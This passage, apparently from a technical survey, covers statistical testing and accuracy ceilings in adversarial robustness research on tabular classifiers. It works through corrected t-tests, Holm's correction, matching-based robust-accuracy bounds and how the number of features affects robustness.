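A test's result may also change if the same dataset is randomly split in a different way. Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, call a test's replicability low if its outcome depends strongly on the split. They recommend the corrected t-test with repeated cross-validation.

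### Is the correction too cautious?

The term n_test/n_train comes from guessing that the correlation ρ equals the share of rows in the test set. If the true correlation is lower, the correction overestimates the noise. With ten splits, 20% test data and a true correlation of 0.05, the sample variance should be multiplied by about 0.15 instead of 0.35, so the corrected t-value would be about a third too small.

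Nadeau and Bengio checked the test on small datasets, drawing 500 samples of 300 rows each from a letter-recognition dataset and comparing a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour rule. The uncorrected test's false positive rate was far above the intended level. With 10% of the rows used for testing, the corrected test's rate was usually at or slightly below that level.

Eve and colleagues found that the corrected test usually missed real differences. They compared three image networks in pairs at five training sizes, using 20% of the rows for testing, and checked the results against the true ranking. The networks truly differed in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In nine of those 14, the corrected test with 20 splits never detected the difference in 50 runs, and its highest detection rate in any of them was about 32%. Yet at the two largest sizes, the average over 20 splits ranked the weakest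 network last in every run. When they compared a network with itself, the test gave false positives less than 3% of the time on average, below the intended 5%.

*Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) offers similar theoretical evidence from a different kind of statistical test that also reuses rows across folds. In that setting, the correction overstates the variance with three or more folds in the typical case, while the ordinary paired t-test understates it whenever the correlation is positive. The paper also warns that no change to the variance helps if the averaged result does not follow a bell curve.

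None of this work measured robust accuracy on small tables, where rows that fail on every split could make ρ higher. The corrected test is still the safer basis for claiming that one method is better. But the test is conservative and can miss real differences, so a non-significant result does not show that two methods are equal.

### Many budgets, attacks and datasets

A robustness paper might compare two methods at four budgets on five datasets, which takes 20 tests. If the methods were equally good in every case, and the tests were independent with a 5% false positive rate each, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests at neighbouring budgets use the same rows, so their results tend to agree and the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

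Holm's correction, published in 1979, keeps the chance of any false positive among k tests at or below 5%, however the tests are related. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/k, the next smallest with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. Only the results before that point are significant.

Suppose McNemar's test at five budgets gives these disagreements:

| Disagreements (A–B) | p-value | Holm's limit | Significant after correction |
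|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 10–1 | 0.012 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 11–2 | 0.022 | 0.017 | No |
| 8–1 | 0.039 | 0.025 | No |
| 5–3 | 0.727 | 0.050 | No |

Four of the five p-values are below 0.05, but only two remain significant.

The procedure keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. Suppose k₀ of the comparisons involve no real difference. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least k₀ comparisons remain, so the limit for the p-value is at most 0.05/k₀. The chance that any of the k₀ p-values is that small is at most k₀ × 0.05/k₀, which is 5%.

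Correcting for multiple tests makes differences harder to detect on small tables. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0025, which requires at least ten disagreements in one direction, or a gap of 16 percentage points on 62 rows. Choosing one main budget and one attack before seeing any results avoids most of this loss of power.

Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026), a study of disease recognition from brain tissue, compares pairs of image models with the corrected t-test, then applies Holm's correction to the six comparisons within each task and metric. This limits the risk of a false positive within each group of six, but not across the whole paper.

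### An example from intrusion detection

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, November 2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, corrects across a much larger group of tests. Zaro trained four detectors, including a random forest and the boosted-tree model XGBoost, on records of network connections (flows). The study used five random seeds, each with its own split and training sample, and tried to disguise known attacks by changing 42 of the 82 features.

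The exact McNemar tests compare each detector with itself, based on whether it detects each flow before and after the change. Zaro ran 360 tests, one for every combination of detector, method of changing the flows, budget and seed, and applied Holm's correction once to the whole set. None of the random forest's tests was significant at any budget.

With 360 tests, 14 flows all changing in the same direction are enough for significance. The strongest attack on the random forest in these tests used 2,253 flows per seed, and 14 flows are 0.6% of that. A non-significant result therefore makes a large drop in detection unlikely. On a dataset of 62 rows, 14 rows would be a gap of 22.6 percentage points, so a non-significant result would be only weak evidence against a large drop.

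The study mainly compares detection of disguised attacks with detection of attack types that Zaro left out of training, and it pairs the results by seed. With five seeds, a signed-rank test (which uses the signs and relative sizes of the differences) cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, for the same reason that McNemar's test cannot with five disagreements. Zaro therefore used a paired t-test for each of the four detectors, with Holm's correction. Every adjusted p-value was at most 0.00096.

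These t-tests do not correct for shared rows, although all five seeds draw on the same dataset. The omission probably makes little difference to the conclusion. The random forest has the weakest result, with a gap of 23.5 points and a t-value of about 8.7. Correcting for the study's 70/30 splits would reduce the t-value to about 4.9, giving a p-value of about 0.008.

### Power

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose that, over all possible patients, A alone is robustly correct on 15% and B alone on 5%, so A's true robust accuracy is 10 points higher. On 62 test rows, the exact McNemar test has a power of about 32%, so about two studies in three would find no significant difference. On 137 rows, the power is roughly 70%. Reaching 80% would take about 170 test rows, or a dataset of about 850 rows with a fifth held out.

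A result of "no significant difference" on a small dataset is weak evidence that two methods perform equally well. If A and B disagree on 12 of 62 rows and each is right on six of them, the measured gap is zero and p is 1, but the 95% interval for the true gap still extends about 11 percentage points in either direction.

Low power also distorts the significant results. No gap under 9.7 points can be significant on 62 rows, so if the true gap is 5 points, every significant result in the right direction shows a gap at least 1.9 times too large. A reader who sees only the significant results will overestimate the better method's lead.

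### Testing for practical equivalence

Bayesian tests can provide evidence that two methods, A and B, perform about equally well. The researcher chooses a region of practical equivalence, a range of performance gaps too small to matter, such as 2 points either way. The test then combines the data with a prior, an assumption about which gaps are plausible before seeing the data, to give three probabilities: that A is better by a gap outside the region, that B is, and that the gap lies within the region.

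For repeated splits, a common version uses a prior that favours no particular gap. The posterior for the true difference is then a t-distribution centred on the average observed difference, with the standard error from the corrected t-test. In the earlier example, A led by an average of 5 points over ten splits, with a standard deviation of 6. The probability is 79% that A is better by more than 2 points, 17% that the methods are practically equivalent, and 4% that B is better by more than 2 points. These probabilities are more informative than p = 0.19, which might lead a reader to treat the methods as equal.

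If the average difference were zero with the same spread, the probability of practical equivalence would be 41%. If the average difference were 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 1 point, the probability would be 99%. The method still relies on Nadeau and Bengio's guess about ρ. A wider region of practical equivalence also makes equivalence easier to establish, so researchers should fix its width before they see the scores.

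## What the attack budget means on each dataset, and the best score possible

Even precisely measured scores from two datasets may not be comparable, because the same attack budget can be much harder to withstand on one than on the other. Vos and Verwer (2022) calculated the accuracy ceiling, the highest robust accuracy any classifier could reach on a given sample at a given budget, for eight datasets. An L∞ budget of 0.1 on scaled features doesn't change the ceiling for cylinder-bands, but it lowers the ceiling for blood-transfusion to 76.2%, the accuracy of always predicting the majority class.

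### Budgets in scaled and original units

Ordinary and GROOT trees tied on blood-transfusion and haberman at ε = 0.1, probably because the budget is in each column's original units. The 2020 paper by Vos and Verwer doesn't mention rescaling the features, and its scores make sense only if the budget is in those units. The low ceiling could also produce ties, since they are likely when nothing can beat the majority baseline, but it probably isn't the cause here.

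In blood-transfusion, where donors gave between 1 and 50 times, a budget of 0.1 lets the attack change the number of donations by 4.9 if the data is scaled first, but by only 0.1 if it isn't. The values are whole numbers, and ordinary trees usually put their thresholds halfway between neighbouring values, so a change of 0.1 can't move a row across such a threshold. Haberman also contains only whole numbers. On both datasets, ordinary trees, GROOT trees and trees grown with Chen and colleagues' method have the same average score and the same spread over five folds, as they would if the attack had no effect.

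The 2022 paper, which does scale the features, reports very different scores. An ordinary tree on diabetes has a robust accuracy of 28.6% at ε = 0.09, compared with 72.0% at ε = 0.1 in the 2020 paper. On banknote-authentication, a table of measurements from images of banknotes, GROOT scores 68.4% at ε = 0.09, compared with 94.3% at ε = 0.1 in the 2020 paper. The two papers also differ in tree depth and in how they split the data, but those differences could hardly explain gaps this large.

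On scaled features, robust trees still score higher than ordinary ones when the best possible score is low. On blood-transfusion at ε = 0.03, the ordinary tree scores 62.7% and the GROOT tree 76.7%. An attacker can push an ordinary tree far below the baseline of always predicting the majority class, and robust training brings the score back to roughly that baseline.

Unscaled budgets may also have widened the large gap between GROOT and ordinary trees on breast-cancer in the 2020 paper. A change of 0.1 can cover most of a column's range if the range is narrow but almost none of it if the range is wide, so a robust learner can gain a lot just by splitting on the columns with wide ranges.

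### The ceiling as a matching problem

Two rows of opposite classes conflict if the attacker can turn both into the same point. Under L∞, they conflict exactly when they are at most 2ε apart, because their midpoint is then within ε of each. A classifier gives that point only one label, so it can't be robustly correct on both rows.

An invented example has eight rows, two scaled features and an ε of 0.1. Two rows with opposite labels conflict if they differ by at most 0.2 in each feature.

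| Row | Class | Features | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | (0.10, 0.20) | – |
| A2 | 0 | (0.30, 0.50) | B1 |
| A3 | 0 | (0.45, 0.65) | B1, B3 |
| A4 | 0 | (0.90, 0.80) | – |
| B1 | 1 | (0.40, 0.55) | A2, A3 |
| B2 | 1 | (0.75, 0.35) | – |
| B3 | 1 | (0.35, 0.82) | A3 |
| B4 | 1 | (0.60, 0.10) | – |

A matching is a set of conflicting pairs in which no row appears twice. The largest one here has two pairs, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3. Each pair costs any classifier at least one error, and the pairs share no rows, so every classifier makes at least two errors. The ceiling is therefore at most 6 out of 8, or 75%. If ν(ε) is the number of pairs in a maximum matching among n rows, the general formula is

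$$\text{ceiling}(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\nu(\varepsilon)}{n}.$$

The matching must be as large as possible. Pairing A3 with B1 leaves no second pair, and the resulting ceiling of 87.5% is higher than any classifier can reach.

The argument so far shows that no classifier can do better than the formula. A classifier can also match it. Removing A2 and A3 leaves no conflicts, so a classifier that predicts class 0 within 0.1 of A1 and A4 and class 1 everywhere else is robustly correct on all six remaining rows. The same construction works for any vertex cover, which is a set of rows that includes at least one row from every conflict. The fewest possible errors therefore equal the size of the smallest vertex cover.

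Vos and Verwer complete the proof with König's theorem. By this theorem, the smallest vertex cover in a bipartite graph, where every link joins one of two groups to the other, is the same size as the largest matching. The theorem applies here because every conflict joins class 0 to class 1.

To prove it, take a maximum matching and start from every class-0 row without a partner. Follow every conflict to a class-1 row, go from that row to its partner, and repeat until you reach no new rows. Let Z be the set of all rows visited, including the starting rows. The cover consists of the class-1 rows in Z and the class-0 rows outside Z.

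- **Every conflict has a row in the cover.** If the class-0 row is outside Z, it belongs to the cover. If it is in Z, the class-1 row is in Z too, and so belongs to the cover.
- **Every row in the cover has a partner.** Class-0 rows without partners are in Z, so they are not in the cover. If a class-1 row in Z had no partner, swapping the paired and unpaired conflicts along the path to it would produce a larger matching, which is impossible.
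- **No two partners are both in the cover.** If a class-1 row is in Z, its class-0 partner is in Z as well, and so is not in the cover.

The cover therefore has at most one row per matched pair. It also needs at least one per pair, so the number of rows in the cover equals the number of matched pairs. In the example, Z contains only A1 and A4, and the cover is A2 and A3.

The ceiling falls in steps as the budget grows. Below ε = 0.05, none of the eight rows conflict and the ceiling is 100%. At 0.18, the largest matching has three pairs and the ceiling is 62.5%. The ceiling never drops below the majority baseline, because the minority class is a vertex cover. It equals the baseline when every minority row has a different partner in the majority class, as is the case for the roughly 178 minority-class donors in blood-transfusion at ε = 0.1.

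When features are whole numbers, pairs of rows are often exactly 2ε apart, so a small rounding error in the code can add or remove many conflicts. Researchers should check how their code treats these ties.

The same method works for other attackers, as long as two rows count as conflicting when the attacker can move them to a common point. For example, GROOT has a setting in which only malicious rows move. A fraudulent payment and a legitimate one then conflict only if they are at most ε apart, because only the fraudulent one can move. The ceiling is the same as for an attacker who moves both classes with half the budget.

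With three or more classes, the graph is no longer bipartite, and finding the smallest cover is computationally hard in general. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) solves a linear program that also accounts for which groups of three or more rows the attacker can move to a common point. If three rows come from different classes and every two of them conflict, the best possible accuracy depends on whether the attacker can move all three to one point. If so, it is one in three. If the attacker can only bring two together at a time, a partly random classifier can be right half the time on each row. The second case can occur under L2 but not under L∞, where the attacker can move each row anywhere within an axis-aligned box, and such boxes always share a common point if every two of them overlap.

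### The best classifier over all possible rows

The matching gives the ceiling for one sample. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, describe the equivalent for all the rows that a population could produce. They look for two regions, S₀ and S₁, that are at least 2r apart and together capture as much correctly labelled probability as possible:

$$\max_{S_0,\,S_1}\ \Pr[x \in S_0,\ y=0] + \Pr[x \in S_1,\ y=1] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dist}(S_0,S_1)\ge 2r.$$

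The r-optimal classifier predicts class 0 within r of S₀ and class 1 within r of S₁. Yang and colleagues prove that no classifier has higher robust accuracy at radius r on new rows. When r is zero, it is the Bayes classifier, which always predicts the more likely class and has the highest possible clean accuracy.

When r is above zero, the classifier with the best clean accuracy can be very different from the one with the best robust accuracy. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) gives an example with a single feature, where the more likely class alternates so quickly that each class is the more likely one somewhere within r of every point. An attacker can then always change the Bayes classifier's prediction, so its robust accuracy is zero, while a constant prediction has a robust accuracy of 50%. If the probability of class 1 follows a sine wave between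 0 and 1, the Bayes classifier's clean accuracy is about 82%, so a researcher who looked only at clean accuracy would choose the less robust classifier.

Similar ideas set limits on other scores. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) derives an upper limit on certified robust accuracy from the overlap between class distributions. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) uses the two-class conflict graph to find the lowest possible cross-entropy loss, which penalises a classifier for giving the true class a low probability.

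Nobody knows the true distribution behind a real table, so Yang and colleagues approximate the r-optimal classifier by adversarial pruning. They remove the fewest training rows needed to leave no conflicts at radius r, then train an ordinary classifier on the rest. With two classes, the removed rows are a minimum vertex cover. The share of training rows kept is therefore the accuracy ceiling of the training set. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that, as the number of rows grows, pruning followed by a suitable nearest-neighbour method approaches the r-optimal robust accuracy when tested at a radius slightly below r.

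### Choosing three budgets for each dataset

Vos and Verwer use the ceiling to choose their budgets. If ε is too small, the attacker does not lower the ceiling, and if it is too large, no classifier can beat a constant prediction. They therefore pick three budgets for each dataset, at which the ceiling has fallen 25%, 50% and 75% of the way from its highest value to its lowest.

The paper states that the ceiling equals the majority baseline at 100% of the range. The 0% end must be the ceiling without an attacker, which is 100% unless rows of opposite classes have identical features. On ionosphere, the baseline is 64.1%, so the range is 35.9 points. The three ceilings should be about 91.0%, 82.1% and 73.1%, at budgets of 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36 respectively.

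Across the eight datasets, the chosen budgets run from 0.01 on blood-transfusion to 0.45 on breast-cancer and cylinder-bands. These budgets make the comparison informative, but they don't describe a realistic attacker. On blood-transfusion, a budget of 0.01 is about half a donation, which is too small to change a real donor's number of donations. On cylinder-bands, a budget of 0.45 lets an attacker move every feature by almost half its range.

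Yang and colleagues instead prune with r = 0.3 on all nine of their datasets, including one called diabetes. If this is the same table Vos and Verwer use, the best possible score on it is already only about 74% at ε = 0.09, so pruning at 0.3 must remove more than a quarter of the rows. The remaining rows would come mostly from the majority class, and a classifier trained on them may be robust largely because it nearly always predicts that class. Defscore, their measure of a defence's benefit, wouldn't show this because it uses only rows the classifier gets right.

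*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* bases the budget on a model instead of on the conflicts in the data. It trains an ordinary random forest on each dataset and searches for the ε at which an attack succeeds on about 10% of the rows the forest classifies correctly. The budgets range from 0.06 on a German credit dataset to 0.00015 on a fraud dataset. On ionosphere, the budget is 0.04, a fifth of the smallest one that Vos and Verwer use.

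Budgets chosen this way may not be equally difficult for another model, even one of the same type. The study later tuned ordinary forests for both clean and robust accuracy, and their median scores imply attack success rates of about 1% on Adult, a census dataset, and 87% on the fraud dataset. The matching rule avoids this problem because the ceiling doesn't depend on any trained model.

### A rescaled score

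The ceiling and the majority baseline give each dataset its own scale:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy} - \text{majority baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{majority baseline}}.$$

A constant prediction scores 0 and a classifier at the ceiling scores 1. The table below applies this scale to GROOT's test results in Vos and Verwer's 2022 paper, at the smallest of the three budgets. The ceilings follow from the 25% rule, assuming that each range starts at 100%.

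| Dataset | The three budgets | Majority baseline | Implied ceiling | GROOT | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer (683 rows) | 0.28, 0.39, 0.45 | 65.0% | 91.3% | 86.9% | 0.83 |
| ionosphere | 0.20, 0.28, 0.36 | 64.1% | 91.0% | 84.5% | 0.76 |
| banknote-authentication | 0.07, 0.09, 0.11 | 55.5% | 88.9% | 77.5% | 0.66 |
| cylinder-bands | 0.23, 0.28, 0.45 | 64.3% | 91.1% | 73.2% | 0.33 |
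| wine | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 63.3% | 90.8% | 68.0% | 0.17 |
| diabetes | 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 | 65.1% | 91.3% | 64.9% | −0.01 |
| haberman | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 | 73.5% | 93.4% | 72.6% | −0.05 |
| blood-transfusion | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 76.2% | 94.1% | 72.0% | −0.24 |

GROOT's robust accuracies on cylinder-bands, haberman and blood-transfusion are within about a point of each other, but after rescaling, GROOT covers a third of the available range on cylinder-bands and does worse than a constant prediction on blood-transfusion. On diabetes, GROOT and the three solver-based methods whose scores the paper lists separately all score 64.9% at all three budgets. A constant prediction would do about equally well, so we can't use the diabetes scores to tell which of these methods is better.

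Rescaling also magnifies noise. If we treat the ceiling and baseline as fixed, the standard error of the rescaled score is the standard error of robust accuracy divided by the range between them. Cylinder-bands has 56 test rows, so its robust accuracy of 73.2% has a standard error of 5.9 points. Dividing by a range of 26.8 points gives 0.22, so the 95% interval around the rescaled score of 0.33 is about ±0.43. At the largest budget the range is only 8.9 points, and a standard error of 5.9 points becomes 0.66. On blood-transfusion at ε = 0.1, the rescaled score is undefined because the range is zero.

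Within one dataset and budget, rescaling changes neither the ranking of methods nor any p-value, because it shifts and divides every score by the same amounts. It does matter when researchers average over datasets, because a one-point lead becomes 0.04 if the ceiling is 25 points above the baseline but 0.5 if it is two points above. One dataset with a small gap between baseline and ceiling can therefore dominate the average. Vos and Verwer's budgets limit this problem by keeping the ceiling at least a quarter of the range above the baseline. Their pooled results, covered in a later section, average the unrescaled scores.

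### How rows and columns change the ceiling

The ceiling itself depends on n and d. Adding rows drawn from the same population can't raise its expected value. To see why, take a sample of n + 1 rows and a classifier that makes the fewest possible robust errors on it, e. Now leave out each row in turn. In e of the n + 1 cases the missing row is one of the errors, so the classifier's average number of errors on the remaining n rows is

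$$e - \frac{e}{n+1} = \frac{en}{n+1}.$$

Divided by n, this is e/(n + 1), the same error rate as on the full sample. But each smaller sample may have a better classifier of its own, so the average ceiling of the smaller samples is at least as high as the ceiling of the full one. Each smaller sample is also a random sample of n rows, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ceiling}_n] \ge \mathbb{E}[\text{ceiling}_{n+1}].$$

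In the eight-row example, leaving out A2, A3, B1 or B3 gives a ceiling of 6/7, and leaving out any other row gives 5/7. The average ceiling is 78.6%, compared with 75% for all eight rows. Small samples therefore look easier than large ones, even when both come from the same population. By similar reasoning, the expected ceiling is never below the robust accuracy of the r-optimal classifier on new rows.

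This may be why some of GROOT's test scores are above the ceilings implied by the 25-50-75 rule. GROOT scored 77.5% on ionosphere's 71 test rows at ε = 0.36, against an implied ceiling of 73.1%, and 77.4% on breast-cancer at ε = 0.45, against 73.8%. No classifier can score above the ceiling of the rows it is tested on, but a test set with a fifth of the rows usually has a higher ceiling than the whole table. Chance differences between the test set and the rest of the table may also have contributed.

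Adding columns has the opposite effect. An extra column, even one of random numbers, can increase the L∞ distance between two rows but never reduce it. At a fixed ε, it can therefore remove conflicts and raise the best possible score, but it can't create conflicts.

Independent, uniformly distributed features show how quickly conflicts disappear. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by at most t with probability 1 − (1 − t)², or 2t − t². Setting t = 2ε and requiring all d features to be that close gives

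$$\Pr[\text{distance} \le 2\varepsilon] = (4\varepsilon - 4\varepsilon^2)^d \quad \text{for } \varepsilon \le 0.5.$$

At ε = 0.1, this is 0.36ᵈ, which is 0.017 for 4 features and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for 30. With 4 features, a table of 300 rows, half in each class, has about 378 conflicts on average, and roughly nine rows in ten are in at least one. With 30 features, even a table of nine million rows would have only about one conflict. A smaller table has fewer conflicts. With 4 features and only 40 rows, the expected number is 6.7, so the expected ceiling is at least 83%.

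Real features are far from independent and uniform, so real tables have many more conflicts than the formula predicts. For ionosphere's 34 features at ε = 0.20, the formula predicts fewer than 0.01 conflicts in the whole table, but the 25% rule implies a matching of about 31 pairs. The number of columns alone is therefore a poor guide to the best score possible on a real table.

A high ceiling also doesn't mean that a classifier can reach a high score in practice. If the labels in the 300-row table were coin tosses, no classifier could expect to score more than 50% on new rows. With 30 features the ceiling would still be 100%, because it allows for a classifier that has memorised every row's label, whereas a real classifier has to learn from other rows.

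Vos and Verwer found that on some real datasets, optimal decision trees with only one or two levels of splits matched the highest score possible, but they measured this on training data.

Rescaling therefore corrects for differences in class shares and for conflicts visible in the sample. It doesn't correct for how hard the classes are to learn from the available training rows, or for the ceiling's dependence on n and d. Researchers can reduce the effect of n by drawing random subsets of the same size from every table and averaging their ceilings. No similar adjustment works for d, because removing columns also removes information a classifier could use.

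### Binary features

Ceilings based on L∞ are almost uninformative for tables of yes-or-no features. When the features are coded as 0 and 1, any two different rows are exactly 1 apart, whether they differ in one feature or all of them. Below ε = 0.5, only identical rows with different labels conflict. At 0.5 and above, every row conflicts with every row of the other class, and the ceiling drops to the majority baseline, so no budget puts it at 25%, 50% or 75% of its range.

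Yang and colleagues suggest converting binary features into continuous ones before pruning, for example with principal component analysis. This replaces the original columns with weighted combinations of the columns. Distances then vary, but a small change to one of these combinations may not correspond to any change an attacker could make to a real row.

A few binary columns can also inflate the best possible score on a mostly numerical table by preventing conflicts between rows. At budgets below 0.5, two patients of different sex never conflict, even if all their other measurements are identical. One binary column divides the table into two groups with no conflicts between them, and ten can divide it into as many as 1,024.

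Numbering the categories of a column, as *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* does, creates a different problem, because which rows conflict then depends on the order of the categories. With five categories, neighbours in the order are 0.25 apart after scaling, and the first and last are 1 apart.

It is more meaningful to set a separate limit for each column, as GROOT allows. If an attacker can't change a binary feature, only rows with the same value for that feature can conflict. If the attacker can change it freely, the column should be ignored when deciding which rows conflict. The matching method works in both cases, and the ceiling then depends on what the attacker can do.

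## How the number of features changes robustness

Adding a column cannot lower the highest robust accuracy achievable at a fixed L∞ budget, but it can make a trained classifier much easier to attack, because the attacker has one more value to change. The effect depends on what the column measures and how heavily the classifier relies on it.

### How far an attacker can move a linear score

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and compares the score with a threshold. If an attacker changes feature j by δ_j, the score changes by the sum of the products w_jδ_j. Under L∞, the attacker does best by changing every feature by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Under L2, the best change is proportional to the weights. The largest possible shifts are

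$$L_\infty:\ \ \varepsilon\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j| \qquad\qquad L_2:\ \ \varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_j^2}.$$

A row's robustness radius is the gap between its score and the threshold, divided by the sum of the absolute weights under L∞ or by their Euclidean length under L2. The fraud detector in the first section has weights of 1, −1 and 1, and the payment scores 0.15 above the threshold, so the payment's radius is 0.15/3 = 0.05 under L∞ and 0.15/√3 ≈ 0.087 under L2.

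Multiplying the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no predictions, so we can scale the weight vector to length 1. The L2 shift is then ε for any number of features. If all d weights are also equal, each is 1/√d, and the L∞ shift is d × ε/√d = ε√d. At ε = 0.1, that is 0.2 for 4 features and 0.75 for the 57 features of spambase. Equal weights give the largest possible L∞ shift. If a single feature has all the weight, the L∞ shift is 0.1 for any number of features.

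### When extra columns help and when they hurt

The effect of a larger shift depends on its size relative to the distances between rows, which also grow with d. If features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the squared difference between two rows averages 1/6 per feature. The typical straight-line distance is then about √(d/6), or 0.8 for 4 features and 3.1 for 57. An L∞ budget of 0.1 allows a straight-line move of up to 0.1√d, about a quarter of the typical distance at any d. An L2 budget of 0.1 is 12% of the typical distance with 4 features but only 3% with 57, so a fixed L2 budget favours wider tables. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) suggest setting the L2 budget to √d times the L∞ budget, which keeps the change in proportion to the size of the input.

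Even with a fair budget, extra columns can raise or lower robust accuracy. Suppose that within each class, d informative features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that each has a mean of 0.35 in one class and 0.65 in the other. If a linear classifier gives them equal weights and its weight vector has length 1, a row's score lies on average 0.15√d on the correct side of the threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε can shift the score by up to ε√d. Robust accuracy is then Φ((0.15 − ε)√d/0.2), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. Adding features therefore raises robust accuracy when ε is below 0.15 and lowers it when ε is above 0.15.

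| Columns | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 informative | 93.3% | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| 57 informative | over 99.9% | 97.0% | 3.0% |
| 4 informative, 53 irrelevant | 93.1% | 48.8% | 6.1% |

The 53 extra informative columns raise robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 but nearly eliminate it at ε = 0.2. The effect reverses at ε = 0.15, which is half the distance between the class averages. As columns are added, the useful signal grows faster than the attack's effect only when ε is below this value.

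In the last row of the table, the extra columns contain no information, but imperfect training has given each a weight of 0.02, compared with 0.5 for each informative column. These small weights barely affect clean accuracy because the random values mostly cancel out. Under attack, their effects add up because the attacker moves every column in the harmful direction. A later section covers experiments that add noise columns to real tables.

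Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, also argue that high dimension alone does not make linear classifiers fragile. If the weights and features keep the same distribution as d increases, the score grows as fast as the attacker's shift. They trained two linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, one on images of 28 × 28 pixels and the other on images of 200 × 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took L2 changes of 4.6 and 31 respectively. Both are root-mean-square changes of about 0.16 per pixel, although the larger images have 51 times as many pixels.

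### Neural networks before and after training

A small change to a neural network's input has a nearly linear effect, even though the network itself is nonlinear. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use this to estimate how much an attack raises the network's loss, the training penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions. Under L∞, the increase is approximately ε times the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss, one for each input feature.

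The argument starts with a single neuron that has d inputs. Before training, programmers usually give each weight a random value with a variance of about 1/d, so that the neuron's output has a similar size however many inputs it has. A typical weight is then about 1/√d in size, and the sizes of all d weights add up to about √d. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier predicted that this sum would grow in proportion to d, because they kept the size of the weights fixed.

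Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same √d growth holds for a wide range of untrained networks, almost regardless of their architecture. The proof assumes that:

- each neuron outputs zero for negative inputs (a rule called ReLU), which switches off half of its inputs independently of the weights;
- the neurons form layers, and no path through the network crosses the same layer twice;
- the weights average zero and have a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron;
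- weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated;
- every input connects to the output through a similar pattern of paths.

The assumptions about the weights don't hold after training, so the paper also tested trained networks. It enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, then trained a separate network for each size. The sum of the slopes still grew as √d, and the networks became more vulnerable, while clean accuracy stayed the same.

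The effect weakened when the networks trained on attacked images, and it disappeared when the training attacks were strong enough. These attacks used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps that raise the loss while staying within the budget. With this training, the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was about the same at every image size. The √d result therefore applies mostly to ordinary training. It would predict 3.8 times as much first-order damage with 57 features as with 4, but the difference may be much smaller for a robustly trained network.

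### Concentration of measure

A different argument, which applies to every classifier, is that the geometry of the data causes adversarial examples. In a cube with many dimensions, almost every point is close, relative to the cube's size, to any region that fills at least half the cube. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses this property, called concentration of measure, to show when adversarial examples are unavoidable.

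Take a class that the classifier predicts in at most half of the cube of scaled features. Let U be the highest density of that class's rows, where 1 is the density of rows spread evenly over the whole cube. The probability that a random row of the class is either misclassified or within an L2 distance of ε from an adversarial example is at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

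If the class fills half the cube evenly, U is 2, and the bound at ε = 1 is 98.6%. A change of length 1 is half of the cube's diagonal with 4 features, 13% of it with 57, and 1% with 10,000. So as d grows, the attacker can reach nearly every row with a change that is smaller relative to the diagonal.

The argument is much weaker under L∞. At ε = 0.1 the formula gives a negative number, which is useless as a bound. A tighter version from the same paper gives a bound of 19.8% for the same class, regardless of the number of features. A classifier that splits the cube in half at the midpoint of one column nearly matches this bound, because 20% of each class lies within 0.1 of the split. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect wider tables to be less robust under a fixed L∞ budget.

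The theorem also requires U to be finite, which it isn't for many real datasets. The blood-transfusion dataset has two identical columns, so its rows lie in a slice of the cube with zero volume, where the density is infinite. Integer and binary columns have the same effect.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove a version of this objection in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. If a classifier is robust to L2 changes of size ε, at least one class must have nearly all its rows in a small region. With d features, the region's volume is at most about e^(−dε) times the volume in which the classifier predicts that class. At ε = 0.1, this limit is 67% for 4 features and 0.3% for 57. A robust classifier exists if the classes are concentrated in small regions that are also far enough apart. The separation matters because two classes could otherwise occupy the same region. The theorem doesn't provide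 a general way to train such a classifier.

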